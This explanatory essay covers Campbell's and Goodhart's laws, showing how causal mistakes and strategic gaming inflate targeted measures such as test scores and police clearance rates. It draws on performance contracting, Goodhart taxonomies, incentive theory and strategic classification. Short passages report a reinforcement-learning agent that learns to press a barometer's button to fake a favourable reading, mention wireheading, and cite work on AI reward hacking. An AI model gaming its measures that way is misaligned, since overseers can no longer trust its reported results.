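# Teaching to the test and Campbell's law: how causal error and strategic gaming combine when a measure becomes a target

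## Proxies, Campbell's law and four ways a measure can fail

Campbell's law is the claim that the more an organisation uses a number to decide whom to reward or punish, the harder those people will try to influence the number, and the less anyone can learn from it. The best-known case is teaching to the test, in which a teacher whose job depends on exam results prepares pupils for the exam and neglects the rest of the subject. Police forces judged on their crime figures and hospitals judged on their waiting times have had similar problems.

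A number can also rise for good reasons, such as pupils learning more once somebody starts checking. When it rises without any improvement in what it is meant to measure, there are two common explanations. People may have changed something that only accompanies the outcome they want, mistaking it for a cause. Or they may have worked to raise the number itself for their own benefit. Both often happen in the same school or police station, and explaining how they combine requires a few terms.

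### One school district

Suppose a school district wants its children to read well. This is its *goal*, the outcome that the people who set a measure care about. The district can't directly observe how well several thousand children read, so it gives them a test. The score is a *proxy*, or *metric*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. It works reasonably well because children who read better generally score higher. So far, nobody gains or loses anything based on the score.

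Around 1970, many American districts hired companies to teach reading and paid them by results, an arrangement called performance contracting. Hall and Stucker (1971), in *Performance Contracting in Education*, described contracts that based the contractor's payment on pupils' measured achievement, and counted nearly 100 districts that had tried them. A hostile column from January 1971, on the Albert Shanker Institute's site, gave the example of paying $100 for each pupil who makes a year's progress in reading within one semester.

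That rule makes a year's gain on the test a *target*, meaning a metric, or a level of it, that carries rewards or penalties. The district is the *principal*, the party that sets the target. The company is the *agent*, the party whom the principal judges by the target and who can respond to it.

The district can do two things with its scores. It can offer extra lessons to the children who scored lowest last spring. This is *selection*, which means choosing among existing cases by their metric value without changing those values. Or it can try to raise the scores. This is *intervention*, which means acting to change the metric's value.

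A correlation is enough for selection. As long as low scorers tend to be weak readers, the extra lessons go to roughly the right children, and the district need not know why scores and reading ability are related. Intervention requires more than a correlation. Reading ability raises scores, but so do a good night's sleep and seeing the questions in advance, neither of which teaches children to read. The district could not have seen this problem in last spring's correlation, because nobody was raising scores in those ways then.

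### Campbell's two laws

Donald T. Campbell was an American social psychologist who studied how governments can find out whether their programmes do any good. He presented a version of *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* at a conference in Hungary in 1974. Dartmouth College published the paper in 1976, and the *Journal of MultiDisciplinary Evaluation* reprinted it in 2011. Most of it concerns experiments and statistics, but near the end is the sentence now known as Campbell's law. Campbell wrote that the more people use a quantitative indicator for social decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

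Later writers call this Campbell's law, but Campbell wrote of "two laws". The first is that the indicator stops being reliable, and the second is that the work it is supposed to track gets worse. He was right to separate them, because either can happen without the other. A clerk who falsifies a record makes the figures wrong but may not change the work at all. If the clerk instead starts doing the job differently, the work can get worse even though every figure is accurate.

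In some of Campbell's examples, a measure did harm even when the counts were accurate. When an employment office judged its staff by the number of cases they handled, they held quick interviews that did little for anyone. When it judged them by the number of people they placed in jobs, they concentrated on the applicants who were easiest to place and neglected those who most needed help. Soviet factories made their heaviest products when production targets were set in tons. A nail factory made the largest nails under such a target, and the smallest when the target was a number of items.

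The police example shows both kinds of damage. Some American police departments came under pressure over their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes that they solve. Campbell, drawing on a 1966 book by the sociologist Jerome Skolnick, wrote that officers responded by not recording some citizens' complaints, or by recording them only after they had solved the case. A department that solves 20 burglaries out of 100 has a clearance rate of 20 per cent. If it leaves 20 of the unsolved ones unrecorded, the rate rises to 20 out of 80, or 25 per cent, without any extra detective work. An outsider can hardly check this, because nobody else keeps a record of the complaints.

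Skolnick also found that burglars who confessed to more crimes could receive lighter sentences than those who confessed to fewer. American prosecutors commonly offer a suspect a lighter punishment in return for a guilty plea. A burglar caught in the act could improve his bargain by confessing to earlier burglaries that the police had not solved, because each confession closed a case and raised the clearance rate. Skolnick believed that in many cases the burglar had not committed the crimes he confessed to. The practice thus made both the clearance rate inaccurate and the sentences unjust. It also occurred outside America and after the 1960s. Gill (1987), in *Clearing Up Crime*, criticised the police in Merseyside, England, for raising their clearance rates with admissions from prisoners who faced no prosecution for the extra offences.

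The school example is Texarkana, on the Texas side of the state line, where a private company won a federally funded contract for remedial teaching in 1969. ATD's *Washington Report* (1970) named the company as Dorsett. The government was about to sign similar contracts with roughly six other firms. Dorsett used teaching machines and individual lessons for children who had fallen behind, and its pay depended on how much each child's test score rose.

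According to Campbell, the contractors were teaching the answers to specific items that would appear on the final test. They argued that the contract defined the goal as a higher score on that one test, and that they had delivered it. In the terms above, they denied that there was any goal behind the proxy. Most people thought this was a scandal, although Campbell noted that people were still arguing over a milder practice, tutoring children on similar items from other tests. Education Week (1996), summarising a later study of privatisation in schools, said more mildly that the contractor had taught "close to the tests". By the 1971–72 school year, more than 200 districts had signed such contracts. The Education Week summary calls the results of this wider experiment disappointing.

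Campbell wrote that he took his evidence seriously "although it is predominantly anecdotal", and he offered the laws as holding at least for the United States. Most of his cases came from other people's studies, and he cited no source when he attributed an army lieutenant's part in the My Lai massacre to the weekly count of enemy bodies by which the army judged its units in Vietnam. He chose the cases because something had gone wrong, so they show that distortion happens but not how often, or how large it usually is. This limits their support for a law of the form "the more, the more", which is a claim about amounts.

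Campbell came closest to a controlled comparison when he compared Chicago's votes with its census. People in the city trusted the census and suspected the vote, even though elections have elaborate precautions and censuses have hardly any. Campbell thought they were right, because votes had always decided jobs, money and power, while nobody had used the census for political decisions until recently. This is a good observation, but it covers only one city, and elections and censuses differ in many other ways.

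Campbell still thought that achievement tests "may well be valuable indicators" of what children know, provided that teachers are teaching normally and aiming at general competence, but he wanted the indicators to be protected. In Texarkana an outside evaluator had uncovered the problem, and in a later performance contract in Seattle the teachers' union had kept watch, so he proposed that governments include such watchdogs from the start. He also wanted researchers to study the indicators that seemed to resist corruption, such as the census and the cost-of-living index. Like many others, he assumed that several imperfect indicators would be safer than one, though he mentioned a 1956 essay that cast doubt on this.

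The economist Charles Goodhart made a similar point about monetary policy at a 1975 Reserve Bank of Australia conference. He suggested that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed ...". He has since called this a "throwaway remark", according to Radix UK's *Goodhart’s Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*, but it entered the textbooks as Goodhart's law.

### Four ways to fail

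Campbell and Goodhart both predicted that a measure would become unreliable under pressure, but neither distinguished the ways this can happen. Garrabrant (2017), in *Goodhart Taxonomy*, proposed at least four and illustrated them all with basketball, where height is a proxy for skill because tall people tend to be better at the game.

The mildest is *regressional* failure, which comes from noise. A test score is partly reading ability and partly luck on the day:

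score = ability + luck

A district that picks its highest scorers therefore gets some good readers and some lucky ones, and as a group they will read less well than their scores suggest. If the average score is 50, luck averages out to zero, and ability and luck follow independent bell curves of equal width, then the children who scored 70 will have an average ability of 60, because on average half of their 20 points above the mean came from luck. In the basketball version, height does help, but a random seven-footer would probably lose to the best player, who is 6′3″. Garrabrant points out that the highest scorer is still the best bet. The district should just expect that child's ability to be lower than the score. The same effect applies to low scorers. Campbell had heard rumours of remedial programmes that took only the children with the lowest scores on a first test. Many of those children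 had been unlucky, and their scores would rise on the second test even if nobody taught them anything.

*Extremal* failure happens when a metric reaches values far outside the range in which people saw it track the goal. Extreme values may have quite different causes from ordinary ones. Among ordinary people, for example, taller people tend to be better at basketball. But the tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, stood 8′11″ because of a pituitary disorder, and he needed leg braces to walk.

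Somebody who takes up basketball to grow taller has made the *causal* mistake. Height and skill are correlated, but practice improves skill without affecting height. A causal proxy failure occurs when somebody raises the metric in a way that does not also advance the goal. Garrabrant's way to recognise it is to replace intervention with selection. If you just look for people who are already good at basketball, you will find that they are taller than average, and the problem disappears. He did not think the mistake was common. He wrote that people usually avoid the naive version, and that most of the examples he could think of sounded silly, like eating caviar to become rich.

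An *adversarial* proxy failure occurs when an agent with its own aims, knowing the metric, acts in a way that stops the metric from tracking the goal. For example, players who hope to join a professional team, and who know that teams like height, may lie about how tall they are. Once the team starts choosing by stated height, a player who wants a contract has a reason to overstate his, so stated height may no longer track the skill the team wants. Garrabrant considered this the main mechanism behind Goodhart's original law. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, which divides the types into formal subtypes, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) also classed Campbell's law as adversarial.

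Regressional and extremal failures can occur whenever a principal chooses by the metric, even if the things it chooses among are passive. A causal failure requires someone to intervene, and an adversarial failure requires an agent who knows the metric and wants something else. An institution that sets a target for its staff or contractors creates both conditions. It wants the number to change, and it leaves that to the people it will pay or blame for the result.

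This also helps explain how a mistake that sounds silly in one person can become routine in an organisation. The school district does no teaching. It assumes that higher scores will mean better reading, which is a fair assumption under normal teaching. The company it hires is in the classroom every day and can see several ways to raise a score, only some of which involve teaching children to read. Teaching a child to read is slow and may not work by the end of the semester, while teaching the answers is quick and earns the same $100. So the company has a reason to look for the causal gap that the district overlooked, and the district can end up paying for drilled answers without anyone being foolish. Manheim and Garrabrant allow for this overlap between causal and adversarial failure, since they say an agent's causal intervention is one way adversarial failure comes about. The company need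 not be cynical, because a contractor who sincerely believed that drilling those items taught children to read would have sent the district the same scores.

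## How one rise in a score can be both a causal mistake and a strategic response

A sincere contractor and a cynical one can submit the same scores, so before considering their beliefs, it helps to write down how each hour of teaching affects the score and how it affects the children's reading.

### Two weights for every hour

A teacher can spend the week in several ways. Let a₁ be the hours that go to one activity, a₂ the hours that go to another, and so on. Each activity has a metric weight m, the number of points that an hour of it adds to the test score, and a goal weight g, the amount that an hour of it adds to reading. The metric M and the goal G are then

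M = m₁a₁ + m₂a₂ + … + noise

G = g₁a₁ + g₂a₂ + …

Suppose there are only two activities, reading lessons and coaching. *Coaching* means teaching features of a particular test, such as its question formats, that matter little outside it. An hour of reading lessons adds 1 to the score and 1 to reading ability. An hour of coaching adds 3 to the score and nothing to reading ability.

Before any money depends on the score, all the teachers by custom give nine hours of lessons for every hour of coaching, so that the children know what a test looks like. The teachers differ only in how many hours they work. A teacher who puts in 10 hours adds 12 to the score and 9 to reading, and one who puts in 20 hours adds 24 and 18. Apart from noise, the gain in reading is always three quarters of the gain in the score, and a district that plotted one against the other would see a nearly straight line. The line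 is real, but it exists because teachers differ in their total hours and hardly at all in how they divide those hours between lessons and coaching.

Now the district starts paying teachers for each point on the test. The 10-hour teacher moves every hour into coaching, which adds 30 to the score and nothing to reading. The 20-hour teacher changes nothing and still adds 24 to the score and 18 to reading, so the class that gained nothing in reading has the higher score. If every teacher switched to coaching, scores would still vary with hours worked, but no class would improve in reading. The correlation between scores and reading would disappear because teachers changed their mix of hours, even though the weights stayed the same.

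Courty and Marschke (2004), in *A General Test of Gaming*, used this reasoning to test for gaming. They estimated the correlation between a performance measure and an organisation's true goal before and after the measure became a target, and treated a fall in the correlation as a sign of gaming. Data from a public-sector organisation were consistent with their hypothesis.

A weaker correlation does not have to mean a worse outcome, though. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) studied what happens when someone keeps only the cases whose metric exceeds a rising threshold. If the goal and the error in the metric both follow bell curves, and the goal varies more than the error, the correlation among the remaining cases shrinks towards zero while the average value of the goal keeps rising. They call this the benign case. In another of their constructions,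 extreme errors are much more common than extreme values of the goal, and large errors tend to go with low values of the goal, so pushing the metric up drives the goal down to its minimum. Their model contains selection but no agents, so it can't describe a teacher, but a district would still have to check separately whether the score tracks reading and whether reading has got worse. Whether reading gets worse depends a good deal on whether coaching takes time away from lessons.

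### Several tasks and one bonus

Economists used to analyse incentive pay mostly as if the worker had one task. In those models, the main drawback of a strong bonus was risk, because workers who dislike uncertainty want extra pay for the chance of bad luck. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, gave the worker several tasks. One of their examples was a dispute at the time over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to give up promoting curiosity, creative thinking and good speaking and writing to teach the basic skills on the exam.

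In the model, a teacher divides effort between basic skills, which a test measures, and higher-order thinking, which no test measures. For a teacher who doesn't mind risk, the best bonus rate on basic skills is

bonus = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are what a little more teaching of basic skills and of higher-order thinking, respectively, is worth to the employer. C₂₂ is how quickly teaching higher-order thinking becomes more burdensome as the teacher does more of it, and C₁₂ is how much more burdensome it becomes with extra work on basic skills. A teacher who dislikes risk should get a weaker bonus still.

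If the tasks do not affect each other, C₁₂ is zero and the employer should pay the full value of the basic skills. Suppose that they compete, with C₁₂ half as large as C₂₂, and that both kinds of teaching are worth 1. The best bonus falls to 0.5. If higher-order thinking is worth 2, the best bonus is zero, and if it is worth more, the employer would ideally penalise teachers for good results in basic skills. If doing more of one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the best bonus is higher than it would be for basic skills alone.

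Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that a flat wage can be best even when a good measure exists. In their example, a contractor is remodeling a house. The owner can easily measure whether the work finishes on time, but not whether the contractor is careful and gives helpful advice, and without any such care the job is worth nothing. If the contractor can move effort freely between punctuality and care, any bonus for punctuality, however small, leads the contractor to put all their effort into punctuality, which makes the job worthless.

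This conclusion depends on the strong assumptions that effort is perfectly interchangeable between the tasks and that the contractor will do a fair amount of work for a flat fee. The teaching example similarly assumes that teachers will teach some higher-order thinking without extra pay. Where people would do almost nothing without a bonus, the case for a flat wage is much weaker. Dividing the work can also avoid the problem. If one teacher takes basic skills and another takes higher-order thinking, a bonus for the first can't draw time away from the second subject. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) is one of several later works on AI that build on the multitask result.

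### The angle between the metric and the goal

A single number can express how badly a measure misdirects effort. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes performance measures by their distortion and risk. *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (Gibbons, 2001) presents a simple version of the theory that treats distortion as an angle.

Draw the goal weights (g₁, g₂) as an arrow on a sheet of paper, and the metric weights (m₁, m₂) as another arrow from the same point. Suppose the employer pays b for each point of the metric, and the personal cost of each activity is half the square of the effort spent on it. The worker then puts effort b × m₁ into one activity and b × m₂ into the other. The goal weights play no part in the choice, because nobody is paying for the goal. The rate that gives the largest total benefit, after subtracting the worker's costs,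 is

b* = (g₁m₁ + g₂m₂) / (m₁² + m₂²) = (length of g / length of m) × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the arrows. When they point the same way, cos θ is 1 and the rate only has to correct for the units of the metric. When they are at right angles, cos θ is 0 and the employer should pay nothing for the metric.

In the reading example, the goal arrow is (1, 0) and the metric arrow is (1, 3), about 72 degrees apart. If a unit of reading is worth $1, the district does best by paying 10 cents a point, but it still gets only a tenth of the net benefit it could get by paying for reading directly. It would do much worse if it paid the full $1 a point. The teacher would put three times as much effort into coaching as into lessons, and the total effort would cost five times what the extra reading was worth.

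Reading still improves in this version because, as Gibbons points out, the model assumes that activities don't compete for attention. The coaching wastes effort but doesn't displace lessons. When coaching and lessons compete for hours, as in the contractor's case, the same distorted measure can make reading worse.

Gibbons credits Baker with the point that a measure is valuable if it induces valuable actions, whatever its correlation with the goal. A company's accounting earnings and share price may be highly correlated because the business cycle moves both, yet a manager who earns a bonus on earnings has a reason to neglect the long run. Similarly, reading test scores could track reading ability closely across schools because both follow parents' income, and still be a bad basis for pay.

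### The route and the motive

So far we have assumed that the teacher knows exactly what each hour of coaching does. But the weights describe only the activity, so an hour of coaching adds 3 to the score and nothing to reading, whatever the teacher believes. We can therefore ask two separate questions about an action. The first concerns its route, or whether it affects the metric through the goal. The second concerns the motive, or whether the agent knew the metric and chose the action because of it. Combining the possible answers gives four cells.

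| | The agent did not choose the action for the metric | The agent chose the action for the metric |
|---|---|---|
| **Each score still comes from reading ability** | Ordinary good teaching: no failure | Choosing which pupils' results to submit: adversarial failure without a causal one |
| **Scores rise by a route around reading ability** | A sincere reformer drills test skills, believing that they are reading skills: causal failure | A teacher coaches, knowing that it does little for reading: causal and adversarial failure together |

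Someone can raise a score through a causal mistake without having any private aim. Ashton (2020), in *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning*, built a small simulation of this. A dog wants to go for a walk without a coat if it is going to be sunny. A barometer in the house predicts the weather fairly well, but it also has a button that sets the reading to high. Ashton trained two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, which learn by trial and reward, to choose for the dog. When the true air pressure was hidden, one algorithm learned in all ten training runs to press the button whenever the reading was low and then go out without a coat. The other learned to wait for a genuine high reading, and earned about twice as much reward on average. Nobody gained from the false readings. Ashton suspected that the failing algorithm had learned from a store of past experience that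 mixed real high readings with those the button had produced.

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three ways to raise a metric without acting on the goal directly. The first is to set the metric itself, as with the button. The second is to change an intermediate step between the goal and the metric. For instance, good readers tend to finish a reading test, so extra time would raise scores without improving anyone's reading. The third is to act on a cause that the metric and the goal share. Their example is a teacher who trains general test-taking skills when pupils sit two correlated tests. Those skills help on both tests, and once every pupil has them, the scores are likely to be less correlated. The pupils may be no worse off, but further training of this kind can do less and less good.

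Choosing which results to submit involves no such route. If a teacher sends in only the papers of the strongest readers, every score accurately reflects a child's reading, but the average is misleading because the weaker readers are missing. The same cell of the table also contains the best outcome the district could hope for, in which a teacher responds to the bonus by giving better reading lessons. Knowing the route and the motive therefore isn't enough to tell whether a target has worked, and someone still has to check whether the children read better.

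Selection can also produce the effects of gaming when nobody intends to game the test. Suppose that a dozen contractors sincerely disagree about how to teach reading, and the district renews the contracts of those whose students score highest. Those who believe in drilling students for the test will tend to keep their contracts. After a few rounds, the district may have the same classrooms that cynical contractors would have given it.

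### Cobras, and who counts as the agent

Manheim and Garrabrant use the term *cobra effect* for an incentive that leads an agent to produce a causal failure. The term comes from a story, possibly untrue, about British officials in colonial India who paid a reward for dead cobras. Some people bred cobras to kill for the reward, and the story ends with more cobras than before.

Formally, a regulator (the principal) adds its own metric to whatever the agent already wanted:

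agent's new aim = agent's old aim + regulator's metric

The agent then looks for a cause of the metric that the regulator had ignored, because it was invisible or had never varied, and changes it. Cobra breeding was such a cause. While nobody bred cobras for money, dead cobras were a fair sign of successful hunting. In the effort model, breeding is an activity with a high metric weight that people used to spend almost no time on. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a non-causal cobra effect, in which the agent responds to the incentive by selecting cases, as a teacher would by sending in only the best papers.

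In their account, whether altering grades is a causal or an adversarial failure depends on who the agent is. A teacher who changes pupils' grades contributes nothing to learning and makes the grades useless as a measure of it. They class this as a causal failure, because it manipulates the metric directly, but add in a footnote that the case is different if the teacher is an agent. A teacher who inflates the grades she uses to decide whom to help has spoiled her own measure. If the district uses those grades to judge her, the same inflation is an adversarial failure.

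This has led to a complaint that the adversarial category is too broad. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to Garrabrant's original list, observes that the regressional and extremal types have statistical definitions, while the adversarial type is defined by the presence of agents. It suggests splitting the category further, with wireheading as one candidate for a separate type. In wireheading, an agent has so much influence over the reporting that deceiving the principal is easier than achieving the goal. The reply asks whether this belongs with the case of the American mortgage company Fannie Mae, where bonuses for higher reported earnings encouraged executives to inflate the earnings statements and to favour short-term gains over long-term profit. The Fannie Mae case is itself a mixture, since inflating the statements corrupts the report and favouring short-term gains changes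 how the company does business.

Manheim replied that every failure involving several agents is one of the single-agent failures, caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. That is close to treating route and motive as separate questions. Some numbers make it easier to judge whether the broad label is still useful.

### A gain of thirteen points

Suppose a district wants its pupils to master a large set of skills, and its test covers 40 per cent of those skills. Pupils start with 50 per cent mastery of every skill, so the average score is 50. The district then attaches rewards to the test.

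Teachers respond by moving time from untested skills to tested ones. This is *reallocation*, the movement of effort from unmeasured to measured parts of the goal. Mastery of the tested skills rises to 62 per cent, while mastery of the untested skills falls to 45 per cent. Some teachers also correct wrong answers before handing in the papers, which adds 1 point to the average. This is *record alteration*, changing a recorded result without changing the performance it records. The district announces an average of 63, a gain of 13 points.

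True mastery of the whole set of skills is now

0.4 × 62 + 0.6 × 45 = 24.8 + 27 = 51.8

so the announced gain breaks down as follows.

| Part of the gain | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Record alteration | 63 − 62 | 1.0 |
| Reallocation | 62 − 51.8 | 10.2 |
| Real improvement | 51.8 − 50 | 1.8 |

The alteration and the reallocation together make up *score inflation*, the part of a rise in scores that does not reflect greater mastery of what the test is meant to represent. Here it accounts for 11.2 of the 13 points, or about 86 per cent.

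The reallocation part also equals 0.6 × (62 − 45), the untested share of the skills multiplied by the gap between tested and untested mastery, so a broader test would have reduced it. With the same levels of mastery and a test that covered 80 per cent of the skills, reallocation would account for 3.4 points instead of 10.2. The real improvement would have been zero if untested mastery had fallen to 42 per cent instead of 45. It also depends on counting every skill equally. If the district values each untested skill twice as much as each tested one, its weighted average falls from 50 to 49.25.

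Suppose the teachers did all of this knowingly. Both parts of the inflation would then count as "adversarial", although they have little in common. Altering answers did not change what the pupils knew, while reallocation improved some of their knowledge and damaged the rest. If the district retested everyone on a similar test under close supervision, the average would drop from 63 to 62 and the other 10.2 points of inflation would remain. The objection is therefore right about diagnosis, because a district that knows only that its teachers acted strategically does not know what happened to the pupils or which check would reveal it.

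The motive does affect what happens next. A sincere school might have moved its teaching time in the same way because it believed that the tested skills were the foundation for all the others. Its reallocation would also come to 10.2 points, but good evidence that the belief was wrong might change its mind. The strategic teachers would learn nothing new from that evidence, and if the district locked away the answer sheets, they would still have a reason to look for another activity with a high metric weight. As in the performance contracts, the 13 points reflect both the district's causal mistake and the teachers' strategic response to it.

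The split is easy to work out here because the example gives the 45 per cent figure. A real district has no such figure unless someone separately measures the skills the test leaves out.

### Which effort a scoring rule can bring about

If people will respond to whatever rule is set, the district might try to choose one under which honest work is the best response. Computer scientists study this as *strategic classification*, where people who know a decision rule change the information it uses about them. Much of the early work treated every such change as manipulation. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, allowed that some of the effort behind these changes could be desirable and asked when a rule could bring it about.

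In their model, an agent divides a fixed budget of effort among activities. The evaluator can't see the effort, so it computes a score from several measured features, each of which rises with some of the activities. The scoring rule must be monotone, which means that doing better on every feature never lowers the score.

In their example, a student gets one grade for a test and another for homework. An hour of studying adds 2 units to each grade. An hour of cheating on the test adds 3 units to the test grade alone, and an hour of copying homework adds 3 units to the homework grade alone. Studying is therefore the slower way to raise either grade.

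The teacher can still get the student to study by counting both grades. To replace one hour of studying without losing marks, the student needs two thirds of an hour of cheating and two thirds of an hour of copying, which takes twenty minutes longer in total. Suppose for simplicity that each unit adds the same number of marks. If the two grades count equally, an hour of studying adds 2 to the final mark and an hour of cheating or copying adds only 1.5. Studying adds the most marks per hour as long as the weight on the test is between one third and two thirds. If only the test counts, an hour of cheating adds 3 and an hour of studying adds 2.

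If cheating and copying become more productive, at 5 units an hour each, the student can replace an hour of studying with 24 minutes of each, or 48 minutes in total. The student keeps the same marks and can use the 12 minutes saved to gain more, so no monotone grading scheme can make this student spend any time studying.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this kind of substitution is the only obstacle to inducing the activity the evaluator wants. If some mixture of activities does at least as well on every feature with less effort, no monotone rule can induce the desired activity, because the agent would always switch to the mixture. If no such mixture exists, linear programming duality, a standard result about optimisation problems, guarantees a set of weights on the features under which no other activity raises the score more per hour. The same argument extends to combinations of activities.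 A weighted sum is therefore enough whenever any monotone rule would work, so the evaluator doesn't need a more complicated formula. The agent's total effort budget affects which weights are right but not whether suitable weights exist.

Under this result, a district that uses a single test can only get teachers to choose the activity that raises scores fastest. In the reading example, an hour of lessons adds 1 point and twenty minutes of coaching does the same, so no reward based on that test alone can make a teacher with a fixed number of hours choose lessons. Campbell assumed that several imperfect indicators would be safer than one. In this model, he is right when honest work improves several indicators at once and each trick improves only one, but adding indicators does not help if one trick raises all of them with little effort.

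The model also assumes that the agent calculates perfectly and that the evaluator knows how much each activity contributes to each feature. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) relaxes the first assumption by studying agents who may not fully understand the rule or the causal relationships behind it, but the second is harder to drop.

### Why good incentives need causal knowledge

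Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, examined what an evaluator has to know. Their example is a software company that filters job applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects, which anyone can help to write. Skilled engineers contribute more. This may be because contributing makes people more skilled, or because skilled people like to contribute. If applicants respond to the filter by contributing more, their skill rises only if contributing builds skill.

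The paper treats each response as an intervention in a causal model and compares people's true quality before and after:

improvement = average quality after people respond − average quality before

The rule is classified as producing improvement if the difference is positive, and gaming otherwise. This classification depends on the rule's average effect, so a rule can count as producing improvement even if some applicants game it.

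A district can reward a feature that doesn't cause quality and still get real improvement. Miller and colleagues give an example in which a cause X raises quality Y, Y raises a visible sign Z, and the rule rewards only Z. People still improve if changing X and Z together is easier for them than changing Z alone. A test score is likewise an effect of reading ability and not a cause of it, but rewarding the score can improve reading if teaching children to read is the easier way to raise it. Whether a reward leads to gaming therefore depends as much on how hard each activity is for the agent as on the direction of causation.

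Their main theorem shows that any general procedure for designing rules that produce improvement can also be used to find the causal directions in a model, provided it correctly reports failure when no suitable rule exists. Suppose two variables, A and B, are directly connected, but we don't know which causes the other. We use the procedure to look for a rule that will lead people to improve B when changing anything except A is too difficult for them. If A causes B, some change in A will raise B, so a suitable rule exists and the procedure must find one. If B causes A, changing A does nothing for B, so the procedure must report failure. The result therefore shows which variable causes the other, and doing this once for each connection gives every causal direction in the model.

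Correlations alone generally can't reveal those directions, so a procedure that always finds good incentives must already contain causal knowledge or have a way to get it. The rule for the homework and the test also requires causal knowledge, since Kleinberg and Raghavan assume the evaluator knows which kinds of effort are worth having.

The theorem assumes that the causal model leaves out no hidden common causes, and that whenever one variable causes another, some change in the cause will raise the average of the effect. The second assumption can fail: if A doubles the size of both good and bad luck, it affects B without changing B's average. The theorem is also about procedures that work in every case, so a district could still find a good rule for one test in one year by luck. Miller and colleagues did not claim that the causal problem is unsolvable. Experiments can show which variable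 causes which when correlations can't. A district could assign some classes to extra lessons and others to coaching, then test both groups on skills that neither had practised.

*The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026) finds conditions under which an evaluator that knows the causes of an outcome can reach the lowest possible error with a rule based only on those causes. People who are willing to change enough move out of the borderline region where the rule makes mistakes. They do this by changing real causes, so their outcomes change too. A rule that relies on accidental correlations risks being gamed. For a school district, the causes of reading ability include the hours and quality of lessons, which it would have to observe inside the classroom.

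## Teaching the content and question types that the test samples

The invented district's test covered 40 per cent of the skills that the district cared about. Real tests usually cover much less. In *Measuring Up* (2008), Daniel Koretz, a Harvard specialist in educational measurement, describes an achievement test as a very small sample of behaviour that people use to estimate a student's mastery of a large *domain*, the whole body of knowledge and skill that the test represents.

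### Forty words out of thousands

Koretz gives the example of a magazine that wants to choose interns partly by their vocabulary. It can't test every word an applicant might know, so it picks 40. Words like "vilipend", which almost nobody knows, and "bath", which everybody knows, wouldn't help it tell applicants apart. The magazine therefore chooses words like "feckless", which some applicants know and others don't.

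Suppose that there are 10,000 words of this middling difficulty and that one applicant knows 6,000 of them. If the magazine picks its 40 at random, she should get about 24 right, give or take three, and the magazine can reasonably infer that she knows about 60 per cent of the 10,000. Suppose instead that somebody teaches her the 40 words just before the test. She scores 40 out of 40, and the magazine would infer that she knows all 10,000 words when she knows 6,016.

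Koretz tells a similar story of an intercepted test and points out that the test had no flaw. The 40 words were well chosen and worth knowing. The mistake was to keep treating them as typical of the other words after someone had singled them out for teaching. He therefore applies "valid" and "invalid" only to inferences from scores, not to tests themselves. For the same reason, a test's good record from a time when little depended on its scores is weak evidence that inferences from them are still valid once jobs are at stake. Ho and Polikoff (2025), in *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*, a chapter in a standard handbook of the field, likewise call validity evidence from low-stakes testing inadequate to support the use of tests for accountability.

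### How teachers can guess the sample

Teachers rarely see the questions in advance, but they don't need to in order to inflate scores. Koretz told Eduwonkette (2008), in *What Does Educational Testing Really Tell Us?*, an interview on an education blog, that scores can be inflated only if the test's content, format, style or scoring is somewhat predictable. Tests usually are predictable, and a state that wants to compare this year's pupils with last year's has a good reason to make the two tests alike.

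Texas published its questions after each round of testing and set new ones the next year. But Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000), in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, observed that each version had much the same question types, terminology, graphics and content as the last. Some schools hired outside contractors to help teachers or students prepare. Education Week (2008) found similar repetition in New York. One question there gave a town's population as "three thousand nine hundred eight" and asked pupils to choose the same number in digits. Pupils still had to know the answer, but a teacher who has seen such a question several years running can have them practise numbers with a zero in the middle and spend less time on other ways of testing place value.

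Jennings and Bearak (2014) looked for this pattern in question-level results from maths and English tests in three states. Each state has standards, an official list of what pupils should learn, and the tests consistently emphasised some standards and left out others. Pupils did better on questions about the standards that had made up more of the test in earlier years. We would expect this if teachers were studying past papers, although they may also have thought those standards more important to begin with.

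Even when a test follows the state's standards, it samples only a small part of them, so teachers still have a reason to neglect the rest. This weakens the common argument that teaching to such a test is fine. Koretz agrees that alignment is useful up to a point, because schools should know what the state wants them to teach. But too much alignment can make the test more predictable by drawing attention to the particular way one state presents a skill, and employers and universities won't present problems in that form.

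### Which kinds of preparation are learning

Koretz lists seven kinds of test preparation. Supporters of high-stakes tests hope for three of them: teachers find more effective methods, teachers teach more, or everyone works harder. Within limits, all three produce real learning that shows up on other tests and outside school. Some schools had gone past those limits by cutting young children's recess to make more time for lessons, and Koretz doubted that this even worked. Cheating, at the other extreme, produces no learning.

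Reallocation is harder to judge. Pupils learn whatever gets the extra time, and sometimes this is what the test was for. If ninth graders are weak at basic equations, their teachers should spend longer on equations. Whether the scores become inflated depends on what the teachers drop to make room. The score remains a fair guide to the subject if they drop something unimportant, but it will overstate how much mathematics the pupils know if they drop geometry because this test rarely includes it. Koretz counts alignment as reallocation under another name and judges it the same way. Schools can also reallocate people, and some studies found administrators moving their most effective teachers into the grades that took the important tests.

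Unlike reallocation, coaching can inflate the score for the tested skills themselves. One test-preparation manual advised students to eliminate wrong answers because this is often easier than finding the right one. A student who answers equation questions this way knows less about equations than the score suggests. In the invented district, reallocation left the 62 per cent for tested skills accurate and overstated only the untested skills. Coaching would have made the 62 per cent too high as well. A little coaching can still make a test more accurate. Young children who have never filled in a machine-readable answer sheet should practise once, so that the test measures their reading and not their confusion about the answer sheet.

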